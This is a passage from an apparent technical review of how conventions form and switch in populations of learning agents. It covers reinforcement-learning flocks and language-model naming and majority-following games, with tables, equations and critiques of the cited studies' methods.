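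This shared evidence gradually makes their beliefs alike. If each agent's initial belief has the weight of λ observations, the difference between two agents' beliefs shrinks to λ/(λ + t) of its initial size after t rounds. With λ = 10, it falls to a tenth after 90 rounds. Hu and colleagues prove that the variance of beliefs approaches zero in every network game of this type.

In a stag hunt between two populations, agents initially expected, on average, 30% of the others to hunt stag. When these beliefs varied little between agents, both populations ended up hunting hare. When they varied widely around the same average, both ended up hunting stag, which has the higher payoff.

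A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose stag is the better choice for anyone who expects more than 40% of the others to hunt it. If everyone expects 30%, everyone hunts hare. If 60% of the agents expect half the others to hunt stag and the rest expect nobody to, the average expectation is still 30%, but 60% of the agents hunt stag. The rest see this, raise their estimates past 40%, and switch to stag.

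Varied beliefs can also favour the worse convention. By the same logic, if most agents expect others to hunt stag, a wide spread of beliefs means that more agents doubt this, which can tip the group towards hare. Hu and colleagues also found that initial beliefs did not affect the final outcome in competitive networks.

Hu and colleagues' agents come to agree because they all learn from the same evidence. But Q-learners learn only from their own actions and rewards, and in earlier studies of Q-learning populations, Hu and colleagues note, differences between agents generally persisted. Copies of one Q-learning program can therefore remain different indefinitely even when they follow the same convention, and those with the weakest preference for it are the most likely to deviate.

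Lasting differences in agents' preferences are harder to overcome than differences in belief. Raphael Köster and colleagues studied such preferences in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). Their agents learned by trial and error, without planning ahead, in a game where they could get much of the reward only by acting together. Every convention was better for everyone than failing to coordinate, but subgroups preferred different ones. The agents established conventions and switched between them, and some worked against their own preferred outcome when coordination required it. Because the agents were still learning, these switches may be the same kind of drift that ended the long cooperation between two Q-learners. Telling drift from chance would require restarting the group many times from the same learned state and comparing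 how long each convention lasted.

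## Agents that learn to flock

In the Vicsek model, particles align because the programmer wrote alignment into their rule. Reinforcement learners can instead use a reward to learn how to steer. A flock of such learners can leave a shared behaviour by changing its heading while every agent keeps the same policy (the rule that links what an agent observes to what it does), or by further learning that changes the policy itself.

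### Learning to align

Durve, Peruani and Celani (2019), in *Learning to flock through reinforcement*, gave their agents a reason to stay near others but did not tell them to align. The agents moved at constant speed in a square whose opposite edges were joined. Each one observed only the angle between its own heading and the average heading of the agents within a distance of 1, rounded to one of 32 values. It then chose one of seven turns, up to about 34° either way, and received a penalty of 1 if it now had fewer neighbours than before. Each learner kept a table of the penalty it expected for each turn at each angle. It usually chose the turn with the lowest estimate, but with a small probability ε it chose one at random, a method called ε-greedy exploration.

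In the first experiment, a single learner joined 200 "teachers" that followed a version of the Vicsek rule. Training reduced the share of steps in which it lost neighbours from half to about a tenth. By then it made the same turns as the teachers, although it received no reward for imitating them.

The researchers then removed the teachers and let all the agents start from zero with separate tables. After a few hundred episodes (training runs that each begin with new random positions), the agents had also learned to align, and groups of different sizes did about equally well. With 128 angles and 28 turns to choose from, they lost neighbours in only about 3% of steps. Although they learned separately, the agents arrived at the same policy. When already aligned with its neighbours, every agent estimated a cost of about 0.1 for going straight on and a clearly higher cost for any turn.

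The agents see only relative angles, so their learned policy favours no shared heading over another, and the flock should be able to drift between headings as a Vicsek flock does. This drift requires randomness, and exploration is the only source of randomness in the agents' steering. If the exploration rate ε falls to zero, a fully aligned flock will keep its heading forever.

### Grouping to escape or to find food

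Durve and colleagues treated staying close as a stand-in for aims such as avoiding predators or finding food, and asked whether agents rewarded directly for those aims would also align. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for avoiding a predator, in a system called SELFish. Each agent observed the distance, direction and orientation of the predator and of its nearest neighbours (one or five, depending on the learning algorithm), and chose how far to turn. Its reward was 1 for each step it survived and −1,000 if the predator caught it. The predator chased a random target among the prey close to it, so an agent near others was less likely to be chased.

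Only one of the ten agents learned during training. After each episode, the program copied that agent's neural network to the other nine. The agents came to move in groups with similar headings, though Reynolds's boids were better aligned. When the researchers fixed the predator in one place, the agents gathered as far from it as they could and circled around one another.

Agents that grouped died sooner, individually and as a population, than agents that all followed a simple hand-written rule to turn away from the predator and ignore everyone else. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the learner was stuck in a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that leaves the swarm while the others stay becomes easier prey. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma.

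If the comparison is right, swarming is the only equilibrium, and a population that turned away from the predator would not keep doing so. If turning away is also an equilibrium, the game is closer to a stag hunt in which the population has settled on the safer but worse option. One could test this by placing a single agent that turns away in a population that swarms, and a single agent that swarms in a population that turns away, and measuring how long each survives. Hahn and colleagues did not report either test. It is also possible that the learner did not find the better policy in its 500,000 training steps.

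Copying one policy to every agent also affects how a group might switch behaviour. If the learner's network changes by chance, all ten agents change together after the episode, which is an example of shared noise.

*Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026) trained groups of 25 or 50 agents to search for targets that represented food. Each agent had its own policy and received a reward of 1 for each target it found. Agents could not detect the targets from a distance. Each agent's inputs were the number of steps since its last turn, whether another agent was in view ahead, and whether an agent in view had recently found a target. At each step, it either kept its direction or turned in a random one.

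Agents that could not see far searched alone and stayed scattered. In one setting, agents that could see at least 6 units ahead wandered at random until they saw a successful agent, then headed straight for it, and the group clustered. The researchers set the visual range, so the change from scattered to clustered was caused from outside the group. The change did not become sharper in larger groups. When successful agents stayed marked for longer, both strategies occurred over a wider range of visual distances around the threshold. That range would be a good place to look for spontaneous switches between the two strategies.

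The surroundings can also determine how the group behaves. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained prey that observed up to six predators and six other prey and controlled their own turning and acceleration. The prey lost 1 from their reward when a predator hit them, and a little for using energy and touching walls. Without walls, the prey aligned, and they also drew closer together if predators were present. Between walls, they swirled, with or without predators. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Matter*, a 2025 review, reports simulated fish that learned four formations, including a rotating ball and two kinds of mill, from a reward for the group as a whole. If one trained policy could produce several of these formations, such a school might switch among them as golden shiners do.

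### Staying together without crowding

In unlimited space, alignment alone does not hold a flock together, because small differences in heading gradually spread it out. Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, therefore let agents learn how to combine alignment with attraction. An agent's neighbours are those whose territories border its own, if every point belongs to the agent nearest to it. At each step, the agent turns to the direction of

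(1 − w)V + wR + noise,

where V is the neighbours' average heading and R is the direction to their centre. The agent chooses w from 11 values between 0, which is pure alignment, and 1, which is pure attraction. It bases this choice on a single observation, its average distance d from its neighbours, sorted into 20 ranges.

The penalty for being at distance d is 1/d − 2/√d, which is lowest at d = 1. After each step, the agent's reward is the decrease in this penalty, which is negative if the penalty rose. The agent therefore loses reward by drifting away from its neighbours or by crowding them.

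The researchers trained groups either centrally, with all agents reading and updating one table, or in a decentralised way, with a separate table for each agent. With 100 agents, both methods produced a compact flock with an order parameter of about 0.95, but agents with separate tables needed more episodes. With 1,600 agents, the order parameter was about 0.94 with a shared table and 0.84 with separate tables, and the agents with separate tables partly lost cohesion. Some of them had not explored enough distances to learn a good policy. At this size, a shared table receives 1,600 experiences per step, while a separate table receives only one.

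*Learning to school in the presence of hydrodynamic interactions* (2015) cites similar evidence that sharing a policy cuts training time in proportion to the number of agents. It also notes that sharing has a disadvantage, because simulated swimmers with separate policies could adapt to their own places in the school.

Brambati and colleagues found that agents less than about 2 units from their neighbours learned to align almost completely, except at the very shortest distances, where they learned to steer towards one another. At that range, a single step carries two agents past each other, so they end up farther apart. Beyond 2 units, the agents learned mixtures of alignment and attraction that differed between training runs. When the researchers replaced these mixtures with random values of w, the flock stayed together and aligned. So learners can have different policies, or change part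 of their own, without visibly changing the flock.

To test whether the crowding penalty mattered, the researchers replaced d in the cost with d + 1. These are the two costs at several distances:

| Average distance d | Original cost | Cost without crowding penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.91 |
| 2 | −0.91 | −0.82 |
| 4 | −0.75 | −0.69 |

The new cost function always favours being closer. Agents trained with it learned to steer almost entirely towards their neighbours and formed a compact swarm with no common heading. The original cost function penalises agents that are already close for moving closer still, and they can avoid this by flying in parallel, which keeps them at roughly the same distance. The new function has no such penalty, so the swarming agents do not need to align.

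The researchers caused this change from flock to swarm by altering the reward. They also found that flocking persisted under smaller shifts, up to about d + 0.6, so the reward has something like a tipping point. To test for hysteresis, they would have to change the reward gradually while a trained flock kept learning, and then change it back.

### Several common velocities

*Mean Field Games Flock! The Reinforcement Learning Way* (Perrin, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of a learned flock with more than one equilibrium. In a mean-field game, infinitely many identical agents each respond to the distribution of the whole population. The paper's algorithm, Flock'n RL, repeats three steps. A neural network learns the policy that best responds to the average of all earlier populations, another network estimates the population that would result if every agent used that policy,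 and the algorithm adds this population to the average.

In the simplest example, an agent observes its own position and velocity and chooses its acceleration. Its reward is its squared speed, minus the squared difference between its velocity v and the population's average velocity m, minus a charge for accelerating. Without that charge, the reward simplifies to

2v·m − |m|²,

where v·m is the horizontal parts of the two velocities multiplied together, plus the same for the vertical parts. Each part of v can range from −1 to 1. If the population drifts even slightly to the right and upwards, each agent therefore does best by moving right and upwards as fast as it can, at (1, 1). The other three diagonal velocities, (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are equilibria for the same reason.

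When the initial velocities favoured no direction, Flock'n RL ended at one of the four equilibria at random. When the researchers biased the initial velocities towards one equilibrium, it ended there. This follows from the formula, which puts the best reply in the same quadrant as the population's average velocity, so each quadrant acts as a basin of attraction. There are four equilibria only because the limits apply separately to the horizontal and vertical parts of the velocity. If the limit applied to total speed, every direction would be an equilibrium, as in the Vicsek model.

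In another example, the reward drew agents to either of two parallel lines. The groups on the two lines moved in the same direction if every agent counted equally in the average, but could move in opposite directions if near neighbours counted much more than distant ones. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also reports bands that move in opposite directions, in agents that each try to maximise their influence over their own future observations.

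Flock'n RL shows which equilibrium a population reaches, but is not suited to measuring how long it stays there. It models an infinite population, in which majorities cannot arise by chance, and its simplest example also has no noise in the agents' movement. The average over earlier populations also changes more slowly with each one added, since the hundredth contributes only 1% of it.

### Changing heading and changing policy

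*Adaptive dynamics of Ising spins in one dimension leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of a learned flock changing its heading. The simulations had 1,000 or 3,000 particles on a ring, each with its own table. A particle observed whether it was moving with or against the local majority, then chose whether to reverse. As in the experiment by Durve and colleagues, it received a penalty of 1 if it lost neighbours.

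When a particle's typical step was about a third of its interaction range, nearly all the particles gathered into one dense flock, which reversed direction at irregular times even though every parameter stayed fixed. Each reversal began when a small cluster moving the opposite way formed at the front of the flock. The cluster then grew like the droplets in the flocks of Benvegnen and colleagues, which followed hand-written rules.

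The average time between reversals fell exponentially as the exploration rate ε rose. At ε = 0.02, about 1% of particles reverse at random in each step, or about 30 in a flock of 3,000. The fitted curve levels off at a finite time as ε approaches zero, whereas in the stag-hare game the waiting time grows without limit as mistakes become rarer. The particles' random step lengths may be able to reverse the flock without any exploration, or the curve may not hold below 0.01, the lowest rate tested. Kumar and colleagues do not report how the reversal time depends on the number of particles.

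The flock was compact just after a reversal and then slowly spread out until the next one. Its chance of reversing may therefore rise with time, unlike that of a metastable state. When particles took much longer steps, the group cycled, reversing at every step with occasional spells of disorder.

The particles kept learning throughout, so these experiments do not strictly show a flock with a fixed policy. Learning is unlikely to have caused the reversals, though, because the learning rate was only 0.001 and a reversal took only a few steps, in which a cost estimate can change by less than about 1% of its full range. Freezing the tables after training and measuring the reversal time again would show whether it did.

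Agents that follow a fixed rule can also form and dissolve flocks because their beliefs change. In *Emergence and Collapse of Leader–Follower Flocks through Phantom Targets* (2026), Shinohara, Morita and colleagues simulated three identical agents that use a fixed inference rule and do not learn from rewards. Each agent estimates the others' positions from noisy observations and moves towards where it expects them to be. Sometimes an agent almost stops updating its estimate of one partner and heads for a "phantom target", a place where that partner no longer is. It then moves nearly straight, and the other two follow. The flock usually breaks up when the pull back towards the others balances the pull of the phantom target. Over 100 runs, flocks repeatedly formed and dissolved, and different agents took turns leading.

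None of these studies measured a spontaneous move from one settled policy to another. Durve et al. and Brambati et al. tracked how agents that initially knew nothing settled into flocking. Such a move would be very unlikely in the trained flocks of Brambati et al., because agents learn and explore less each time they repeat a choice. With 100 agents, a million repetitions of a choice reduce its learning and exploration rates to about 0.16% of their starting values.

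The penalty used by Durve and colleagues also allows conventions other than flying straight, though they do not discuss them. Suppose that at every step each agent steers 11° to the left of its neighbours' average heading. The flock then flies in a circle, but its members stay aligned and keep their neighbours. An agent that flew straight would drift out of place and lose some of them. Circling left or right is therefore as good a convention as flying straight. Agents that are just starting to learn probably settle on flying straight because their random turns left and right cancel out.

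If learning continued at a constant rate, a flock might move from one of these conventions to another by chance. With separate tables, many agents would have to change their estimates at about the same time, so the time before a switch should grow steeply with group size. With a shared table, one misleading run of experience could make all the agents start circling together, and circling would then be the best choice for each of them. A larger group would not prevent this unless the programmer also lowered the learning rate, because 100 agents overwrite a shared table 100 times as fast as one agent.

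## Language models agreeing on a name

A flock of reinforcement learners can change its behaviour because rewards keep altering its members' policies. Language-model agents usually have fixed weights, so a group of them can switch conventions only through changes in what its members remember. The naming game limits that memory to a few past encounters, which lets researchers list every possible memory and measure how the model responds to each.

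### The rules

The game goes back to Luc Steels's 1995 work on how a population could build a shared vocabulary. In the language-model version, a program repeatedly draws two agents at random from a group. Both choose a word from the same list at the same time. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points; if not, each loses 50. Each agent then sees the other's choice.

An agent's prompt contains the rules, its last five encounters and the points it earned in them. The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the agent must say what Player 1 should choose to earn the most points. The prompt doesn't mention a group or a change of partner, so no agent can aim for a convention that everyone shares. The program also shuffles the list of words each time, because models often favour the first option.

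If a share x of the group uses a word, using it earns an average of 150x − 50 points, so the more common of two words is always better to use. Unlike in the stag hunt, neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance can favour one convention over another, because every word is equally good once everyone uses it.

### Agreement and collective bias

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran this game with four models that newer ones have since replaced: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model, which started with empty memories and a list of ten letters to choose from. Several letters were about equally common at first, then one spread rapidly until every agent used it. Every model's groups agreed by round 15 (a round is as many encounters as there are agents), except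 Llama 2's, which took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

The groups agreed on some letters more often than others, partly because of the individual models' preferences. When the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly began with "A", and their groups agreed on it. But groups also favoured certain letters when their members had no initial preference, an effect the researchers call collective bias.

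The clearest case used only the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even split, yet all 40 of their groups agreed on M. Llama 3 groups also chose M every time, and Llama 2 groups did so 36 times out of 40. Claude groups chose M 26 times out of 40, which is weak evidence of bias because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

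The bias comes from how agents react to their first few encounters. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats its letter, and after one mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. From the third encounter on, it treats Q and M differently. An agent that has matched on Q and then meets a partner using M has a 94% chance of choosing M next. In the reverse case, the chance of choosing Q is 84%. Agents therefore switch from Q to M a little more readily than from M to Q, and each new M user increases the chance that others will meet one.

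In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may simply be reproducing material about such games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models and depend on interaction, which memorised results would not easily explain. Ashery and colleagues had also found collective bias with random six-character strings and reworded prompts. The dispute over where the agents' habits come from has little bearing on switching, since a group's behaviour follows from its members' choice probabilities whatever their origin.

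### How many committed agents overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues next tested how easily outsiders could change a convention. They filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter, then made some agents use the other letter in every encounter. They counted a convention as overturned when 95% of recent encounters succeeded, and for most models this had to happen within 30 rounds.

| Model | Groups that had chosen M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
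|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn the group's letter ranged from 2% for Llama 3 at Q to 67% for Llama 2 at M. For the three models with a clear collective bias, the favoured letter was harder to overturn. With too few committed agents, the group settled into a mixture, with the committed agents using their letter and most others keeping the old one.

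The researchers caused these switches by changing the group's membership. The figures may also overstate the true tipping points because of the time limit. With a slightly smaller minority, the old convention might be only metastable, so that chance would overturn it after 100 or 1,000 rounds.

Newer measurements show a similarly wide range. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents in a group of 24 (25%) overturned a convention after 162 encounters, or about seven rounds. Earlier experiments with people required the same share. But two models abandoned their convention at 20%, five did so only at 30% or more, and two kept theirs at every share tested. Two others never formed a convention.

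Llama 3.1 groups left Q without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues call this a spontaneous switch, but the groups started at Q only because the researchers had filled their memories with it. They moved to M immediately, so Q was probably not an attractor, and the move is better described as settling. If ten committed agents converted a Llama 3.1 group from M to Q and were then removed, the group should soon return to M. A Claude group would probably keep its new letter, which would be hysteresis. The researchers did not test this by removing the committed agents.

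### Why larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a way to simulate much larger groups. With two words, an encounter can leave four different records in an agent's memory, depending on what the agent and its partner chose. An agent with up to five remembered encounters can therefore be in

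1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

memory states. For each one, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and read off the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent then looks up its current memory in this table and draws a word, without another call to the model.

This shortcut seems reliable. The 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* compares one model's probabilities with 1,000 written answers in each of 64 memory states. The differences were statistically significant in four states, about as many as chance would produce. Groups of live models also showed much the same collective bias as simulated groups.

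Flint and colleagues extracted tables from GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and Llama 3.1, and used eleven pairs of socially sensitive words. In groups of 24, they found that interaction could do three things to individual preferences:

- **Amplify them.** With "American" and "Mexican", Llama and GPT-4o groups agreed on the word their members initially favoured more often than the members' own preferences would suggest.
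- **Create a preference.** With "White" and "African", neutral agents formed groups that favoured "African".
- **Reverse them.** With "straight" and "gay", agents that initially leaned towards "straight" formed groups that favoured "gay".

The standard naming game with simple biased agents produces only the first effect. The direction of a group's preference also depends on the model. Individual agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost alike, but Qwen and Phi groups favoured "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his".

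Larger groups agreed on the favoured word more consistently. These are the results for GPT-4o with "White" and "African":

| Number of agents | Share of groups agreeing on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can spread either word to everyone in a small group, but luck averages out in a large group, so a small advantage is enough to decide the outcome. In a simplified model where each agent makes its first choice by tossing a coin and the favoured word wins if at least 45% of agents choose it, that word wins in 62% of groups of 10, 86% of groups of 100 and 99.9% of groups of 1,000.

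The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Two Llama agents always agreed on the same word from the pair "short" and "tall", whereas chance still affected Qwen groups of around 10,000 agents choosing between "Black" and "White". Size can also determine which word a group favours. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of at least six. Large groups still agreed quickly, since the most common time to reach agreement grew only as the logarithm of group size.

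Agents in this game see only their partners' choices. When agents see everyone's opinion instead, increasing the group's size can prevent agreement, because their tendency to follow the majority may weaken as the group grows.

### Which agreements are stable

Flint and colleagues also wrote a mean-field description of the game. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

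dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term removes every agent in state k that has an encounter. The second adds every agent that is in state k after its encounter, including those that were already in it. Because agents are paired at random, the probability that the two who meet are in states i and j is the product x_i x_j.

At consensus, every agent remembers five matches on the same word. To test whether this state is stable, the researchers calculated whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks. The disturbance's long-term growth rate is the largest eigenvalue of the equations near consensus, so the group returns to consensus if that eigenvalue is negative and moves away if it is positive.

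For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the preprint gives eigenvalues of −0.616 at "White" and −0.918 at "African". One unit of time in the equation is half a round, so a small disturbance eventually shrinks by about 71% per round at "White" and 84% at "African". Both words are therefore attractors, and a large group placed at "White" should stay there. Groups of 1,000 always chose "African" because every group started with empty memories, and that starting point lies in the basin of "African".

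Counting the word pairs by the signs of the preprint's eigenvalues shows how much the models differ:

| Model | Both words stable | Only one word stable | Neither word clearly stable, or one borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

A group can switch from one convention to another only if both are stable, as they are in 32 of the 44 combinations. Where only one word is stable, as for most Llama pairs, a group that agreed on the other word would drift back to the stable one.

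Large Llama groups never agreed on two of the pairs. With "less" and "more", both kinds of consensus are unstable, so the group is pushed away from each and remains mixed. With "old" and "young", one consensus is unstable and the other is borderline, with an eigenvalue of almost zero. The preprint calls these mixtures "metastable", but nothing in the equations suggests that a large group would eventually leave them, so in this report's terms each mixture is probably the attractor.

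### Whether a settled group could leave

Flint and colleagues ended each run when at least 98% of the last 3N encounters had been matches, where N is the number of agents, or after 1,000 rounds. Their results therefore show how groups reach a convention, but not how long they keep it. The rule also counts a group as agreed when a few members may still be using the other word. For 24 agents, it allows one mismatch in the last 72 encounters.

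The preprint calls consensus an absorbing state, which a group can never leave. But its own derivation shows that this is strictly true only if an agent with five remembered matches repeats the word with probability 1. A language model's formula for choosing words gives every word a probability above zero. If both words keep some probability in every memory state, a finite group can get from any collection of memories to any other. Each stable consensus is then only metastable, meaning that the group will eventually leave it by chance.

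The practical effect depends on how small the probability is. If each choice had a 0.1% chance of being the other word, a settled group of 24 would produce one deviation about every 21 rounds. Most deviations would die out, but occasionally several would come close enough together to switch the group. If the chance were one in a billion, no experiment would ever record a switch. Sampling settings can even reduce the chance to zero. Ashery and colleagues let the model draw only from its ten most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), so a letter outside the top ten could not appear.

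Tests by Ashery and colleagues suggest that models differ here. The researchers started groups at consensus on M and let them run for 100 rounds, ten times for each of two models. Llama 3.1 agents occasionally tried Q, but the group always returned to M. Llama 3 agents never left M in tens of thousands of choices, so their rate of deviation was below roughly one in 10,000. Yet Llama 3 groups were more easily disturbed when the researchers added one agent committed to Q. Some of the other agents then briefly had memories full of successful matches on Q. A group whose agents rarely deviate can still have a weak tendency to return to its convention.

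Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group keeps its convention "indefinitely". In their main persistence test, groups of every model except Llama 3.1 kept the letter they started with, but each model had only three to ten runs. Even ten runs of 100 rounds without a switch can only rule out average switching times below about 330 rounds. A convention that lasted 1,000 rounds on average would still have about a 37% chance of lasting through all ten runs.

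The extracted tables would allow a much better test with little extra work. Small groups could start in agreement on the less favoured word and run for millions of rounds without the stopping rule. QwQ-32B with "man" and "woman" looks promising, because consensus on either word is stable but a disturbance at "man" eventually shrinks by only about 5% per round. Small Llama groups with "less" and "more" would also be worth testing. Some of them reached agreement by chance, and since neither consensus is stable, a single deviation might be enough to start moving them away from it.

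Such a test would also show how the switching time depends on group size, which nobody has yet measured. The time should grow roughly exponentially with the number of agents, because simulated agents draw their words independently and any agent can meet any other. If so, larger groups would choose their convention more predictably and also keep it much longer.

Networks could affect whether a population can leave its convention, since a new one can spread from a small cluster if agents meet only a few neighbours. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studied groups of 16 language-model agents with three contacts each, but it also treats agreement as absorbing (permanent once reached) and ran for at most 100 rounds of the whole group. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) used the tables of Flint and colleagues on networks for up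 to 100,000 rounds. That would be long enough to observe many switches if they occurred every few thousand rounds, but the paper measures convergence by the round at which the success rate first exceeds 98%, which doesn't record later switches.

### Listeners and temperature

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used an older form of the game in which agents keep lists of words instead of records of encounters. A speaker picks a word from its list, and the listener's model outputs yes or no. After a yes, both agents delete every other word, and after a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it is missing.

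Two probabilities describe a listener. π is the probability that it says yes to a word on its list, and φ is the probability that it says yes to a word that is not. In the classic game without language models, π is 1 and φ is 0. The researchers tested smaller models in groups of up to 150 and found three types of listener:

- **Permissive.** Llama 3.1 8B often accepted unfamiliar words, especially at high temperature. φ reached about 0.5 early in the game at a temperature of 2.
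- **Nearly deterministic.** Mistral 7B almost always recognised words on its list and soon stopped accepting others, whatever the temperature.
- **Conservative.** Phi-3 14B rarely accepted unfamiliar words but also rejected many familiar ones. π fell from about 0.75 at a temperature of 0.05 to about 0.30 at a temperature of 2.

When only two words remain, let u be the share of agents that have only the first word minus the share that have only the second, and let z be the share that have both. In a very large group,

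du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u.

A small majority therefore grows if 3π − 2φ is greater than 1, and shrinks otherwise. For Mistral, 3π − 2φ − 1 is about 2, the largest possible value. For Phi-3, it falls from about 1.25 at the lowest temperature to −0.1 at the highest. At the highest temperature, a very large group should no longer reach agreement, but groups of 150 still did, perhaps because chance can get a small group past a weak barrier to agreement.

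Raising the temperature from near 0 to 2 made Llama groups take about four times as long to agree but had no measurable effect on Mistral groups. Phi-3 groups were slowest at the lowest temperature, because agents collected more than 30 words each and had trouble discarding them. De Nobili and colleagues write that all three models always reached consensus, but also report that Phi-3 groups at this temperature had not reached it after 175,000 encounters.

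The listener types may partly reflect an oddly worded prompt. The prompt lists the listener's words and asks, "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the speaker's word. An agent that already has the word could reasonably answer no, but that answer counts in the game as a failure to recognise the word. The researchers acknowledge that another wording could change both probabilities, but they did not test one.

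Agreement in this version is absorbing, because once every list contains the same single word, no speaker can say anything else and neither answer changes a list. A spontaneous switch is therefore impossible at any temperature. In the game of Ashery and colleagues, every agent can choose either word in every encounter, and temperature affects how often a settled agent deviates. If the odds in favour of the established word are 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are about 9,800 to 1 at 0.5, the value that Ashery, Flint and their colleagues used, and only about 10 to 1 at 2. Flint and colleagues found that their main results held at other temperatures, but those results concern how groups reach agreement. How long groups keep it should be far more sensitive to temperature.

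### Mixed groups and short messages

All these groups consisted of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models of different strengths from seven families and found that the stronger model's preferred word usually took over. All the models tend to repeat the majority word in their memory, and the paper attributes the result to larger models doing so more consistently. It describes the group as moving downhill on an energy landscape whose deepest valley is the strongest model's word. A group in a shallower valley should then be easier to dislodge, so adding a few copies of a stronger model might work like adding a committed minority, even though those copies can switch words.

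Flint and colleagues also tested a variant in which an agent gives a brief reason for its choice, and the reason becomes part of the memory of the encounter. Neutral agents still produced biased groups, and larger groups still agreed on the favoured word more consistently. The researchers have not yet established whether messages can reverse individual preferences. They tested fewer and smaller groups in this variant because each choice requires the model to write text.

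When agents can exchange messages, an agent's memory can no longer be reduced to 1,365 states, because two agents with the same record of matches may have read different reasons. Messages could make a settled group less stable. An unusual argument for the other word might persuade several agents that would have ignored a mismatch alone, and copies of one model are likely to find the same arguments persuasive. But agents might also hold on to the established word more firmly if they keep giving one another reasons for it. One could test which effect is stronger by starting groups with and without messages at the same consensus and comparing how long they keep it.

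## Language models that follow the majority

An agent in the naming game learns about its group from one partner at a time. De Marzo and colleagues instead showed each agent every other agent's current opinion and gave it no memory. The agent's next choice can then depend only on how the others are divided, as in the majority-copying model. The researchers could therefore measure the majority force directly and use that model's formulas to predict how a group will behave.

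### Choosing again with every opinion in view

Each agent holds one of two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", and half the group starts with each. At every step, a program picks one agent at random and gives it a list of all the other agents, identified by random names, and their opinions. The agent then chooses which opinion to support. The prompt does not offer a reward, mention agreement or include the agent's own current opinion.

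In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous within ten rounds in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did, and Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but did not reach it in time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's study was published in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, but the results reported in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* are for the same generation of models. These models are now outdated, and evidence about newer ones comes from other studies.

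For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed the curve (1 + tanh(βm))/2. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned slightly against small majorities.

Many models prefer one letter to another. To cancel this preference, the program randomly swapped the names of the two opinions before each update. But swapping turns the preference into extra noise, which makes the majority force look weaker than it is. For example, an agent with a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.3 towards the letter k would appear to have a majority force of about 1.4. This effect was probably small for k and z because the preference between them was mild. The preference between "yes" and "no" was so strong that the curve no longer had its usual shape.

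### Three regimes and a critical size

De Marzo and colleagues count a group as coordinated only if it is unanimous. Their groups therefore fall into three regimes:

- **No coordination.** If β is below 1, the group stays close to an even split.
- **Partial coordination.** If β is between 1 and about (ln N)/2, the group keeps a majority on one side, but some agents nearly always dissent. Unanimity requires a rare fluctuation, and the wait for it grows exponentially with N.
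- **Full coordination.** If β is above about (ln N)/2, the group soon becomes unanimous, in a time that grows only as the logarithm of N.

The second threshold can be interpreted as the point where a settled group has about one dissenter on average. An agent that sees a unanimous group picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a settled group of N agents has about N e^(−2β) dissenters on average. That number falls to one when β = (ln N)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

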